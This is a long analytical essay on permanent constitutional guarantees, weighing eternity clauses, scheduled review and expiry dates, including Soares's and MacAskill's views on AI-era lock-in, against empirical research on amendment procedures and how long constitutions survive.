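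An eternity clause might not save the group either. A majority large and patient enough to win both votes could probably capture the courts or replace the constitution. But it would have to break the law to do so, which would give judges, soldiers and foreign governments a reason not to cooperate. Under the simulator, the same majority could persecute the group lawfully.

Albert makes no exception for atrocities, but his own reasoning seems to require one. He rejects permanence because citizens must stay free to redefine their state. People whom the majority has killed, enslaved or disenfranchised have lost that freedom and cannot vote later to undo the decision. A permanent ban on such acts would protect that freedom. It is much harder to say the same of a permanent official language or budget rule.

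### Moral progress and expiry dates

Writers on the long-term future worry less about one country's citizens than about everyone who will ever live. Nate Soares works on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he expects that a small group may have to take drastic action to stop AI from destroying humanity, but argues that the group must not go on to decide what the future will be like. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. People today would think that a tragedy, and later people may well think the same if we locked in ours.

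Soares therefore wants the group to end the immediate danger before making any lasting decisions, and then to hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He would prefer a short period of reflection to a long one if a short one were enough.

The Roman example is a strong argument against making a full moral code permanent, because a Roman code would have included slavery. It is less clearly an argument against a short list of permanent prohibitions. The Senate outlawed human sacrifice in 97 BC, and making that ban permanent would have done no harm that anyone can now see. The problem with a Roman list would mostly have been what it left out, which does little damage if later people can add to the list.

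One reader of Soares's post, who shared his fear of lock-in, found the question of atrocities extremely hard, since leaving the future free also leaves people free to torture. The reader most dreaded being offered a button that would end suffering but also lock in the reader's own opinions about what makes a life go well. A narrow ban on atrocities aims to end the suffering without locking in those opinions. Soares's advice about timing would still rule out making such a ban permanent during the emergency, but it would allow a provisional one. His process of reflection would also need some protection, at least against anyone seizing control of it.

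Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a drafting rule to address the same concern. MacAskill thinks AGI could make it possible to enforce commitments indefinitely, so he suggests making them explicitly temporary, with a clause in every major new law or institution requiring people to reauthorise it after a set period, such as twenty years. He quotes Jefferson's letter in support. The period could also be measured in "subjective" time, ending once computers had done a certain amount of computation, presumably because if AI speeds up thought and social change, twenty calendar years could contain far more of both than they do now.

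MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Moorhouse's staged deals between great powers rely on much the same idea.

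MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where people do not yet know enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space and perhaps the governance of projects to build AGI. Most of these are richer settlements, and he does not include a plain ban on torture. But a ban can also depend on questions that people do not yet know enough to answer. The "universal promise" would forbid designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering, and to apply it, people would have to decide which AI systems have minds and can suffer.

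Expiry dates are also risky for a ban worth keeping, because its opponents only have to block renewal. If each renewal had a 1 per cent chance of failing, a ban that came up every twenty years would have about a 40 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in a millennium. If those twenty years were counted on a subjective clock running ten times as fast, a lapse in that millennium would be almost certain. People could often restore a lapsed ban, but perhaps not if somebody had used the gap to become an immortal dictator.

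Scheduled review avoids this problem. In the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, Jörg Tremmel proposes that commissions reconsider the constitution at fixed intervals, while every provision stays in force unless somebody succeeds in changing it. Each generation would get a regular chance to correct the constitution it inherited, and the difficulty of passing anything new would help keep the ban in place.

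## The case that written amendment rules matter less than practice

Some scholars doubt that the written amendment procedure largely decides whether a rule can change, though defenders and critics of permanent guarantees both tend to assume it does. These scholars point to countries where judges and legislators have changed what the constitution does without changing its text, and to others where politicians rarely use an easy amendment procedure. If they are right, an unamendable clause may do less harm than its text suggests, but also provide less protection.

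### Change without amendment

In *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001), the legal scholar David Strauss argued that, at least since the country's first few decades, the US constitutional order would have looked much the same without a formal amendment process.

The history of child labour law in the United States shows how practice could matter more than written amendment rules. In 1916 Congress barred the products of child labour from trade between the states. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918, ruling that the power to regulate interstate commerce did not extend to manufacturing. Congress then tried taxing employers who used child labour, and the court struck that down too. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would have given it the power to limit or prohibit the labour of anyone under eighteen. The amendment needed 36 of the 48 states, and only 28 ever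 ratified it. But Congress passed a new child labour law in 1938 without the amendment, and in 1941 the court upheld it and overruled its 1918 decision. The commerce clause had not changed, but President Franklin Roosevelt had by then appointed a majority of the judges.

Congress therefore gained the power that the failed amendment would have given it, 23 years after the court first refused it. According to the Amendments Project's *Child Labor Amendment*, the new law exempted agriculture, which left 70 per cent of child workers unprotected, and Congress did not restrict farm work outside school hours until 1966. The amendment would not have prevented this, because it would have allowed Congress to restrict child labor without requiring it to do so.

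Many other central rules of American constitutional law are missing from the text. Strauss (2013), in *Not Unwritten, After All?*, notes that the Constitution does not explicitly forbid racial segregation or apply the Bill of Rights to the states. It also does not state the principle of "one person, one vote."

Denning and Vile, in *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, accept that amendments are often neither necessary nor sufficient for constitutional change, but deny that this makes them irrelevant. Presidential term limits show what an amendment can add. George Washington left office after two terms, and no president won a third until Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940. The Twenty-second Amendment turned the two-term custom into a numerical limit in 1951. A number leaves judges very little room for reinterpretation, unlike a phrase such as "commerce among the several States".

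Informal change also makes it harder to know what the rules are. *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, describes how, before the Civil War, politicians who wanted a more active federal government avoided proposing amendments because doing so would have implied that the Constitution was defective. They expanded the government's role anyway when they were in power, so historians and lawyers struggle to trace how federal power changed. That is a problem for people who rely on a guarantee and need to know what it covers now.

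### The evidence for amendment culture

The American cases might be exceptional. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, used data on 790 past and present constitutions to test whether features of the amendment procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that must approve, predict how often countries amend their constitutions. These features were "never statistically significant", and some had the opposite relationship to the one expected. For instance, constitutions with higher voting thresholds tended to have more amendments.

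The amendment rate under a country's previous constitution predicted its current rate better than the formal amendment rules did. Ginsburg and Melton used that earlier rate as a measure of amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the issue. Two countries with identical procedures could amend at very different rates if people in one saw amendment as routine maintenance and people in the other saw it as tampering.

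Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that context matters but doubt that a single number can capture it. In the United Kingdom, Parliament can change the constitution by ordinary law, but politicians' self-restraint makes the constitution more stable than that rule suggests. In Greece, the drafters required a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment so that the people would have a say, but voters mostly choose a party for other reasons. The main obstacle to amendment there is distrust between the parties, which someone who read only the constitution's text would miss.

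Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured attitudes directly, using survey-based indices of national culture to study up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. They found more amendments in countries whose people were more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty. Once they accounted for these attitudes, the amendment rate under the previous constitution was no longer a statistically significant predictor. This supports the idea that culture matters, but suggests that the earlier rate measures it poorly. The survey data are also weak, since they come largely from employees of one company, IBM, in the 1960s and 1970s.

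### Tsebelis's reply

The political scientist George Tsebelis gives the most detailed defence of written rules in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021). His main statistical objection is that the amendment rate under the previous constitution acts as a lagged dependent variable (an earlier value of the outcome being modelled), and including one can hide the effect of other causes.

Suppose that country A requires a referendum on every amendment under both its old constitution and its new one, and amends in one year out of ten under each. Country B never requires a referendum and amends in four years out of ten under each. Suppose the referendum requirement causes the whole difference. The old rates still predict the new ones perfectly, so adding the requirement to a model that already includes the old rates would not improve its predictions. This is a realistic worry, because countries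 often keep their amendment rules when they replace their constitutions.

Tsebelis also argues that the old amendment rate may be irrelevant because the old rules no longer apply. This is less convincing, since attitudes can outlive a constitution and Ginsburg and Melton wanted to measure attitudes. But the old rate reflects both attitudes and rules, so it cannot show which matters more.

The set of 790 constitutions includes those of dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the amendment procedure along with the rest of the constitution. Tsebelis therefore studies only 94 democracies, and only the years when they were democratic.

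He also needed a better measure of constitutional rigidity. Earlier indices disagreed about which constitutions were rigid, and few pairs had a correlation above 0.5. If researchers measure rigidity badly, they may find no effect even when there is one.

Tsebelis builds his index from veto players, adding up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment and counting a referendum as another body. A simple majority in parliament scores 0.5, and a referendum adds 0.5. Greece needs a three-fifths majority in one parliament and a simple majority in another, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10.

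Legislatures with two chambers need an adjustment. If every party has the same share of seats in both, a proposal that passes one chamber should pass the other, so the index treats them as a single body. The more the chambers differ, the higher the score. If party *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of the seats in one chamber and *y*ᵢ in the other, the distance between the chambers is

*d* = √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²]

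and the index multiplies the required majority by 1 + *d*. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers, and *d* is 0.281, which gives 2/3 × 1.281 = 0.854. Tsebelis then adds 0.01 for each minor obstacle, such as a quorum or a delay, and subtracts 0.01 if there is an alternative procedure. Germany gets an extra 0.01 because it counts two-thirds of all members, including those who are absent, so its final score is 0.864. The scores of the 94 democracies run from 0.5 to 1.51, with an average of 0.88.

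The index simplifies a good deal. It treats a referendum and a vote by a newly elected parliament as equally hard to win, though voters and legislators may want different things. Where a constitution offers several procedures, it scores the one listed first, but politicians will use whichever is easiest. Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi, for example, could not expect two-thirds of senators to vote to reduce their own powers, so he chose simple majorities and a referendum, which he lost.

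The index's most important omission for permanent guarantees is special rules for amending particular provisions. Germany would have the same score without its unamendable clause. The results therefore show what happens when a whole constitution is hard to amend, and are only indirect evidence about unamendable clauses.

Tsebelis found that more rigid democracies amend less often, with a correlation of −0.335. This is good evidence that written rules make some difference. But rigidity accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment rates (the square of the correlation), which leaves a lot that politics and culture could explain.

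### Why an easy procedure is not enough

Tsebelis concludes that flexibility is necessary for frequent amendment but not sufficient. A demanding procedure keeps amendments rare even when many people want them, but amendments may also be rare under an easy procedure if people are happy with the constitution they have.

This produces a pattern that statisticians call heteroskedastic, meaning that the outcomes are more spread out in some parts of the data than in others. Here is an invented example with ten countries:

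| Amendment procedure | Years with an amendment in one decade, by country | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Countries with the hard procedure can be expected to pass very few amendments, while those with the easy one may pass almost any number. A standard linear regression assumes that the spread in amendment numbers is the same for all countries, so it treats the wide spread among flexible countries as noise. Tsebelis estimates the average and the spread together, so the narrower spread among rigid countries counts as evidence that the rules matter.

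Tsebelis also separates amendments by importance. Most studies count a minor correction and a new system of government as one amendment each. Opponents may not bother to block the correction, but they will use every veto they have against the new system, so the written procedure should matter more for important changes. To test this, he asked experts on each country to rate its amendments as insignificant, significant, or exceptional, meaning that they transformed an area of the constitution. Where the experts disagreed, he used the median rating.

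*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of a later book, extends the analysis to 103 democracies. The table uses its estimates to compare a country where one simple majority can amend the constitution, which has a rigidity score of 0.5, with a very rigid country that scores 1.5. The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Amendments counted | Share of years with an amendment, score 0.5 | Share of years, score 1.5 | Spread, score 0.5 | Spread, score 1.5 |
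|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 7% | 29 | 18 |
| Significant and exceptional | 18% | 3% | 21 | 8 |
| Exceptional only | 6% | Under 1% | 22 | 1 |

The last row fits the theory best. Very rigid countries almost never make exceptional amendments, while flexible countries vary widely. But exceptional amendments are rare everywhere, so that row depends on few cases. For all amendments together, the narrower spread among rigid countries could be due to chance. When the chapter restricts the sample to the 72 countries that meet a stricter standard of democracy, the full model for all amendments narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the model for significant and exceptional amendments still passes it comfortably.

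Demanding amendment procedures seem best at preventing exceptional changes, which are the changes permanent guarantees are meant to prevent. This weakens the claim that written rules hardly matter, at least in democracies where politicians follow them.

### Trust and civic activity

India and Spain both have fairly flexible amendment procedures, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. In 2023 a group of political scientists suggested that social capital, meaning trust and participation in civic life, explains part of differences like this. An amendment takes bargaining and campaigning, and both are easier where people trust institutions and are used to organising. Indians report much more confidence in their government, courts and parties than Spaniards do.

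The researchers first compared 57 democracies using an international survey. Countries with more political trust and more civic activism had more amendments, and countries with higher scores on Tsebelis's index had fewer. Membership in voluntary groups made no clear difference. They then followed 80 democracies over time and found that, in every country except South Korea and Denmark, amendments became more likely as civic participation rose. In the American states, legislatures proposed more amendments when social capital increased, and voters ratified more of them.

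The comparisons over time are more persuasive than the comparison between countries, because a country's amendment rules usually stay the same while participation rises and falls. The researchers also found no sign that amendments increased social capital afterwards. Still, the result depends on the measure used. The activism index combined petitions, boycotts and protests, and petition-signing had by far the strongest link with amendment. It is not obvious why signing petitions should lead to constitutional change while joining groups does not. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* also reports that most cultural measures lose statistical significance when tested alongside the rigidity index.

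Rules and social conditions probably work together. People need a reason to seek an amendment and the means to organise for it, and the written procedure determines how much agreement they need.

### The United States as a test

Members of Congress have proposed about 12,000 amendments to the US Constitution, and 27 have succeeded, or roughly 0.2 per cent. That rate is weak evidence that the Constitution is almost impossible to amend, because proposing an amendment takes little effort, many proposals repeat earlier ones, and most ordinary bills fail too. Ginsburg and Melton argue that the evidence for calling it the world's hardest constitution to amend is weaker than people assume.

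How often amendments succeed is a better guide. The 27 amendments took effect in 16 separate years since 1789, or about one year in fifteen. By Tsebelis's method, the United States should score at least 1.42, the sum of two-thirds for Congress and three-quarters for the states, and slightly more after adjusting for differences between the House and the Senate. For scores between 1.42 and 1.5, the estimates for 103 democracies predict an amendment about once every ten to fourteen years. The country therefore amends its constitution nearly as often as its written rules would suggest, and special reverence for the text isn't needed to explain the rate. But actual rates vary widely around such predictions, so one country's close match is weak evidence.

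American practice differs from the written amendment procedure in Article V of the Constitution. According to *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, legally questionable amendments have been the norm in US history. For example, Congress proposed the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789, and the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992. Article V does not settle whether a proposal can stay open for two centuries, so politicians and officials had to decide whether to accept the result, and they accepted it.

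Ordinary laws can also become rigid in practice, without any formal entrenchment. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) compares the Constitution with important statutes that lawyers also expect to stay as they are, including the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act. Congress could amend either act through ordinary legislation.

A rigid constitution may also encourage informal change by giving judges more freedom, because politicians who cannot easily amend the constitution cannot easily overrule a court's interpretation of it. Tsebelis cites research showing that Italy's Constitutional Court objected to laws more often between 1956 and 1992 when the parties whose votes were needed for an amendment were further apart politically. Contiades and Fotiadou caution that nobody has clearly established whether making amendment harder generally leads to more informal change. The child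 labour case fits the idea, but the Supreme Court changed its mind for several reasons, and the failure of the amendment may not have been one of them.

### Cheaper rules that protect less

Informal change can shorten the time people live under a harmful rule and may let them escape it without a revolution, but it does not prevent all of the harm. Congress lacked the power to regulate child labour directly for more than two decades, and many children grew up in that time.

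The same freedom to reinterpret or ignore a rule can defeat a good one. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race, but Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Entrenchment had not protected their right to vote during those 95 years, though it had preserved the amendment's text, which gave Congress the authority to pass the Act.

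Informal change improves the results of a rigid constitution only if people get around harmful rules more often than useful ones. Suppose a guarantee does 100 units of good if people keep it while it is useful, and 100 units of harm if they keep it after it has become harmful. If officials get around it 60 per cent of the time in both situations, the harm falls to 40 units, but so does the good. If they get around it 60 per cent of the time when it is harmful but only 10 per cent of the time when it is useful, the harm is still 40 units, but the good is 90.

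People may escape good rules as well as bad ones. Whether they escape a rule depends largely on who has power and what they want, and the powerful may be the people a good rule was meant to restrain. A defender of permanent guarantees who expects courts to soften the mistakes and enforce everything else needs to explain why the courts would choose well.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different predictions about how long constitutions last. If unamendable or very rigid rules build up pressure for change, as Jefferson feared, countries should replace rigid constitutions sooner. If people respect a constitution more when it is stable, as Madison thought, rigid ones might last longer. If practice matters more than the written rules, the amendment procedure should make little difference to lifespan.

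They also disagree about whether a short text is safer than a long one. Those who emphasise practice would point out that short, general wording is easier to reinterpret, and that reinterpretation may keep the text useful or make it meaningless.

Constitutional promises of a fixed payment or a fixed number of seats, like numerical term limits, leave judges little room for interpretation. They are therefore easier to enforce than vaguer promises, and probably harder to escape without amending or breaking the constitution.

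The hardest disagreement is about whether people will still be able to get around a rule they can't amend. Americans eventually got their child labour law because judges retired and a president could appoint new ones who interpreted the same text differently. If AI systems enforced a permanent rule, and nobody could replace them or change their interpretation, people could no longer count on getting around it this way.

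## Whether rigid constitutions die sooner

Jefferson's warning about blocked change implies that countries will replace rigid constitutions sooner than flexible ones. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tested this on national constitutions since 1789 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* and found that rigid ones were replaced much sooner. Two of the three later doubted their measure of how easy a constitution is to amend.

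### A census of constitutional deaths

The researchers tried to list every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, leaving out the United Kingdom. They counted 792 constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as dead if it was replaced or formally suspended, but not if rulers merely ignored it.

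Lifespan is best measured here with a survival model, because the average age at death is misleading when it leaves out the 192 survivors. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The model estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that a constitution of a given age will die in the next year. A constitution adopted in 1990 and still in force in 2006 adds sixteen years of survival to the data, and nobody has to guess when it will end. The model also estimates a hazard ratio for each feature of a constitution or country, which is the number by which that feature multiplies the hazard. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk at any age, and a ratio of 0.5 halves it.

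Constitutions have lasted a mean of 17 years. Half ended within 18 years, and around 7 per cent ended within two. About 19 per cent lasted 50 years. The mean was 32 years in Western Europe but only 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Even old constitutions can end, as Sweden's did in 1974 after 165 years.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a 2009 book by the same three researchers, puts a constitution's life expectancy at nineteen years. In its conclusion, they call Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire after nineteen years "uncannily prescient". The match is probably a coincidence, because Jefferson's figure came from adult death rates, whereas about half of the replacements in the 2007 data came within three years of a marked move towards or away from democracy.

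The ages at which constitutions die do not point to generational turnover either. In the 2007 paper, the risk of death peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five. In the book, according to a passage quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk peaks once, at fifteen years, with about 27 deaths a year per thousand constitutions, and falls to about 20 by age fifty. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a life expectancy of nineteen years, since nearly 60 per cent of constitutions would still be alive at that age if the risk never rose above 27 per thousand. The rates may describe a constitution with lower risks than usual.

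### The effect of easy amendment

Elkins and his co-authors expected flexible constitutions to last longer. They thought the main threat to a constitution is a president or prime minister who wants to do something it forbids. Such a leader can give up, get the constitution amended or reinterpreted, or get rid of it. The easier it is to amend, the less reason the leader has to get rid of it.

Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted to stay in office, but they had the term limits amended, and their constitutions survived.

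The researchers' statistical results fit this account. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13 per cent for those one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.7 per cent for the first group and 4 per cent for the second.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | Change in the risk of death |
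|---|---|---|
| A recent coup | 2.21 | More than doubles |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | Rises by about half |
| A court with power of constitutional review | 0.57 | Falls by 43% |
| Easiest amendment procedure compared with the hardest | 0.05 | Falls by 95% |

The last row compares the two extremes in the data, so few pairs of real constitutions differ by that much.

Constitutional review is a court's power to decide whether laws comply with the constitution. Elkins and colleagues included it because judges can update a constitution by interpreting it, which lets a country adapt without an amendment. If that is why constitutions with review last longer, the informal changes that critics of written rules emphasise help rigid constitutions survive. But a court might also prolong a constitution's life by enforcing it strictly against an ambitious president. The data record only whether the constitution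 provides for review, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Ginsburg and Melton later found in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* that a formal power of review may not substitute for amendments.

### What the book changed

The 2007 paper treated easier amendment as always better for a constitution's survival. According to *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* (Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, 2022), a review of statistical work in the field, the book found that constitutions lasted longest when amendment was moderately difficult, and that both very easy and very hard procedures shortened their lives.

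In *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, Friedman explains the book's reasoning. A constitution is a bargain between groups, who keep to it while they expect to do better under it than under a new one. A rigid constitution may be unable to bring in groups that have become powerful since it was written, or to adjust the terms between the original groups. But if a simple majority can change everything, the constitution no longer gives anyone stable limits to rely on. This reasoning is consistent with both Jefferson's fear of blocked change under very rigid constitutions and Madison's fear of constant change under very flexible ones.

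The book also seems to claim a smaller effect than the earlier paper. Its statistical chapter, *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, describes constitutional design as almost as powerful as motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths among riders by 39 per cent. The gap between 70 and 13 per cent in the earlier paper implies that easy amendment cuts the risk by more than 80 per cent. The two figures may not compare the same things, but anyone who quotes the earlier gap should know that the book uses a more modest comparison.

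The book linked three design features to long life: flexibility, the involvement of many groups in writing and approving the constitution, and, more surprisingly, a detailed text.

Friedman applies the book's ideas to New Hampshire. The state's constitution of 1776 had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years. Its successor of 1784 required a new convention every seven years to consider revisions, and it is still in force. The convention of 1791 revised it so thoroughly that voters turned down another one for decades. The seven-year requirement is close to the scheduled review Tremmel recommends, and it is encouraging that regular chances to rewrite the constitution did not destroy it. The first constitution's short life is weaker evidence, because its drafters meant it to last only until the quarrel with Britain ended.

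### Measuring ease of amendment

Elkins and colleagues wanted to measure how easy a constitution is to amend from its written procedure alone. They rejected the simplest measure, how often it is amended, because political upheaval can cause both amendments and replacements. But scoring the procedure was difficult, because nobody knew in advance whether, say, a referendum is a bigger obstacle than a two-thirds vote.

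They therefore first used data on every country and year to estimate how each element of the procedure affected the chance of an amendment, allowing for wars, coups, wealth and the other factors in their survival model. Then they calculated how often a country with average values for all those factors would amend under each constitution's rules, and used that predicted rate as their score for ease of amendment.

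Strictly speaking, the method is not circular, even though past amendments go into the score used to explain survival. Two constitutions with the same amendment procedure get the same score, however often each was amended, and the outcome studied is whether a constitution was replaced, not whether it was amended.

A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss. Suppose many unstable countries require a specially elected assembly for amendments, and their leaders usually write a new constitution without trying to amend the old one. Few amendments would pass under that procedure, so it would be scored as difficult in the first step. The second step would then link difficult procedures to short-lived constitutions, even if instability were the only reason those constitutions died young.

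Rare amendment could be a result of frequent replacement as well as a cause of it, because a constitution that lasts only a few years has little time to be amended. This seems most likely to distort the results in Latin America, which has produced almost a third of all constitutions. Most countries in the region adopted a new one between 1978 and 2009, although most of their democracies were stable by then. The other factors in the first step should remove some of this distortion, but only to the extent that they account for what makes a country unstable.

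A separate problem is that some link between rigidity and early death is built into the definition of death. South Korea has had six republics, each with a thorough overhaul of the constitution, but its politicians followed the amendment procedure every time, so the overhauls count as amendments and the constitution counts as having survived. If the procedure had forbidden those changes, the same overhauls would have counted as deaths. The definition is unlikely to explain the whole link, though, because replacements usually change much more than amendments do. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions.

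The results are also less certain than they look. The researchers acknowledge that their two-step method requires larger margins of error than they reported, and that the correction is not straightforward in a survival model. They also filled gaps in the data with averages, which makes the estimates seem more precise than they are.

*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* describes a severe critique of the book on different grounds by Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who write about empirical methods in law. The example it gives is how the book turned an abstract idea, the specificity of a constitution, into a number. This example does not challenge the book's result on amendment, but ease of amendment is also an abstract idea, so a similar objection could apply.

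A more serious objection comes from Ginsburg and Melton's own later article on amendment culture, in which they accepted that existing measures of amendment difficulty, including their earlier one, were flawed and agreed poorly with each other. The 2007 score consists of predictions of how often countries amend their constitutions. The same article found that amendment procedures predict this poorly, so it is unclear what the score measures. Random error alone would normally weaken the score's relationship with constitutional survival, but they found a very strong one. This suggests that the score captured something real about these countries, though it may not have been the difficulty of amendment.

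Tsebelis's work partly supports the idea, because he found that a better index of rigidity does predict rarer amendment in democracies. A survival model that used his index and counted only democratic years would be a fairer test of whether rigid constitutions die sooner.

### Unstable countries and rigid rules

Petersen and Chatziathanasiou do not expect the measurement problems to bias the results in any particular direction. They worry more about omitted variables, which are causes the researchers left out that affect both a constitution's design and its survival. For instance, groups that distrust each other may insist on vetoes over any amendment, and the same distrust may later bring down the constitution.

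An invented example shows how much differences between countries could distort the comparison. Suppose 100 constitutions are in calm countries, where 10 per cent die within twenty years, and 100 are in troubled countries, where 60 per cent do. Rigidity makes no difference in either group, but 20 of the constitutions in calm countries are rigid and 80 of those in troubled countries are. Within twenty years, 50 of the 100 rigid constitutions would die, but only 20 of the 100 flexible ones would. Someone who could not tell calm countries from troubled ones would conclude that rigidity more than doubles the risk.

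Elkins and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rigidity from the effects of a country's circumstances. Their model includes coups, wars, internal conflict, ethnic divisions, economic development and the level of democracy. When they added the crises to a model that contained only the features of constitutions and countries, the hazard ratio for ease of amendment rose only from 0.04 to 0.05. This is good reason to think that visible crises do not explain the result. But distrust and a habit of rewriting constitutions are much harder to measure than coups.

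Such habits seem to matter. The book found that a country was about 12 per cent less likely to replace its current constitution if the previous one had been adopted a decade earlier relative to it. The Dominican Republic and Haiti together account for 53 of the 792 constitutions, and it would be odd to treat these as 53 separate tests of constitutional design. For this sort of reason, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added geography, diversity and historical legacies to the model, arguing that little was known about how long-term factors affect survival.

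Flexible constitutions may also last for reasons other than their flexibility. In Mexico, one party governed for most of the twentieth century. A party that dominant can amend the constitution whenever it likes and has little reason to replace it, which could explain both the frequent amendments and the constitution's survival since 1917. Omitted variables can also hide the harm that rigidity does. The United States constitution is one of the more rigid and by far the oldest national one in the data, but the country's wealth and long independence might have kept almost any constitution in force.

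The book adds case studies because statistics could not rule all this out. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou think these lend real support to the finding on inclusion, since new governments seem less tempted to discard a constitution that many groups helped to write. They find less support for the idea that detail helps a constitution last.

Very rigid constitutions probably die somewhat sooner. The mechanism is plausible, the Brazilian case fits it, and the result holds under the obvious statistical controls. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the gap of 70 against 13 per cent probably overstates it.

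### What a short life costs

A constitution's early death is harmful only if the constitution was worth keeping or if replacing it did harm in itself. Elkins and colleagues think long life is generally good, because political parties, courts and habits of compliance take time to develop around a set of rules. They report that countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received about four times as much foreign investment as the rest, though they do not claim that one caused the other. They also note that France is one of the few countries to have stayed democratic while replacing its constitution periodically. In the book's conclusion, they report some suggestive evidence that periodic replacement has benefits.

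In the conference draft *Measuring Long Run Constitutional Textual Entrenchment and Its Effects*, Alston and Correia use software to measure how much the wording of each country's constitution has changed over its whole history. Countries whose constitutions changed more had weaker governance, lower output per person and lower human development, and the link was strongest for governance.

Alston and Correia also argue that there should be an optimal degree of entrenchment. Some change is useful because later generations want different things from government. But a new constitution is expensive to put into effect, and the more it changes, the more discretion it leaves to whoever is in power at the time. If it then fails to deliver what it promised, people may lose faith in constitutions altogether. Past some point, further change should do more harm than good. This argument is sensible but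 theoretical, and a correlation between more change and worse outcomes cannot show where the optimum is. The correlation may also arise because bad government leads people to rewrite their constitutions. And Alston and Correia measure how stable a text has been, not how hard it was to amend. If rigid rules lead to more replacements, a country that adopts them for stability could end up with a less stable constitution.

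The main drawback of replacing a list of permanent guarantees is that good rules are lost along with bad ones. Brazil's 1934 constitution had extended political rights to most Brazilians, set up a strong judiciary and strengthened the legislature. Vargas voided it to escape the limit on his time in office, which also removed the legal basis for everything else in it. If the limit had been easy to amend, Brazil might have lost only the limit, though a president with Vargas's ambitions might not have stopped there.

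A rough calculation suggests when rigidity is worth this risk. The 2007 estimates give a rigid constitution a 4 per cent chance of dying each year and a flexible one a 0.7 per cent chance. If those estimates are right, and people writing a new constitution copy a good guarantee into it four times out of five, a guarantee that nobody can amend has about a 0.8 per cent chance of disappearing each year under the rigid constitution. Under the flexible one, the guarantee has about a 0.14 per cent chance of disappearing this way, but somebody might also amend it away. The rigid constitution therefore protects the guarantee better only if the chance of such an amendment is more than about 0.7 per cent a year, or one in 150.

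A popular right such as jury trial might well face less risk than this threshold under flexible rules, but a right protecting an unpopular minority might not. The true effect of rigidity on survival is probably smaller than the 2007 estimate, which would lower the threshold and make rigidity look better.

### A study of single clauses

That calculation uses figures for whole constitutions, but a short list of permanent guarantees would not make the whole constitution rigid. Germany has an unamendable clause, yet Tsebelis's index rates its constitution slightly less rigid than the average for democracies. If people can change nearly everything else, they may have little reason to overthrow the constitution. But all the pressure might instead fall on the one rule they cannot change. We can't determine from these studies which is more likely.

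A better study would follow individual clauses. Researchers could combine Roznai and Hein's lists of unamendable clauses with the data on constitutional deaths, then compare constitutions that make a rule unamendable with ones that contain the same rule but allow it to be amended. For each clause, they would need to record whether anybody tried to change it, whether courts or governments got around it, and whether it contributed to the constitution's death. They should also check whether each replacement constitution kept the rule. Otherwise, they would count a guarantee as failing every time a constitution was replaced, even if drafters had copied it through five constitutions.

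A study of whether unamendable clauses make constitutions die sooner would probably miss a 30 per cent increase in the risk of replacement, because it would have too few independent cases. If about 28 per cent of constitutions have such a clause, as in Roznai's collection, researchers would need roughly 560 replacements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size, by a standard calculation. The 2007 model used 571, which would be just enough if every constitution were an independent case, but many come from the same few countries.

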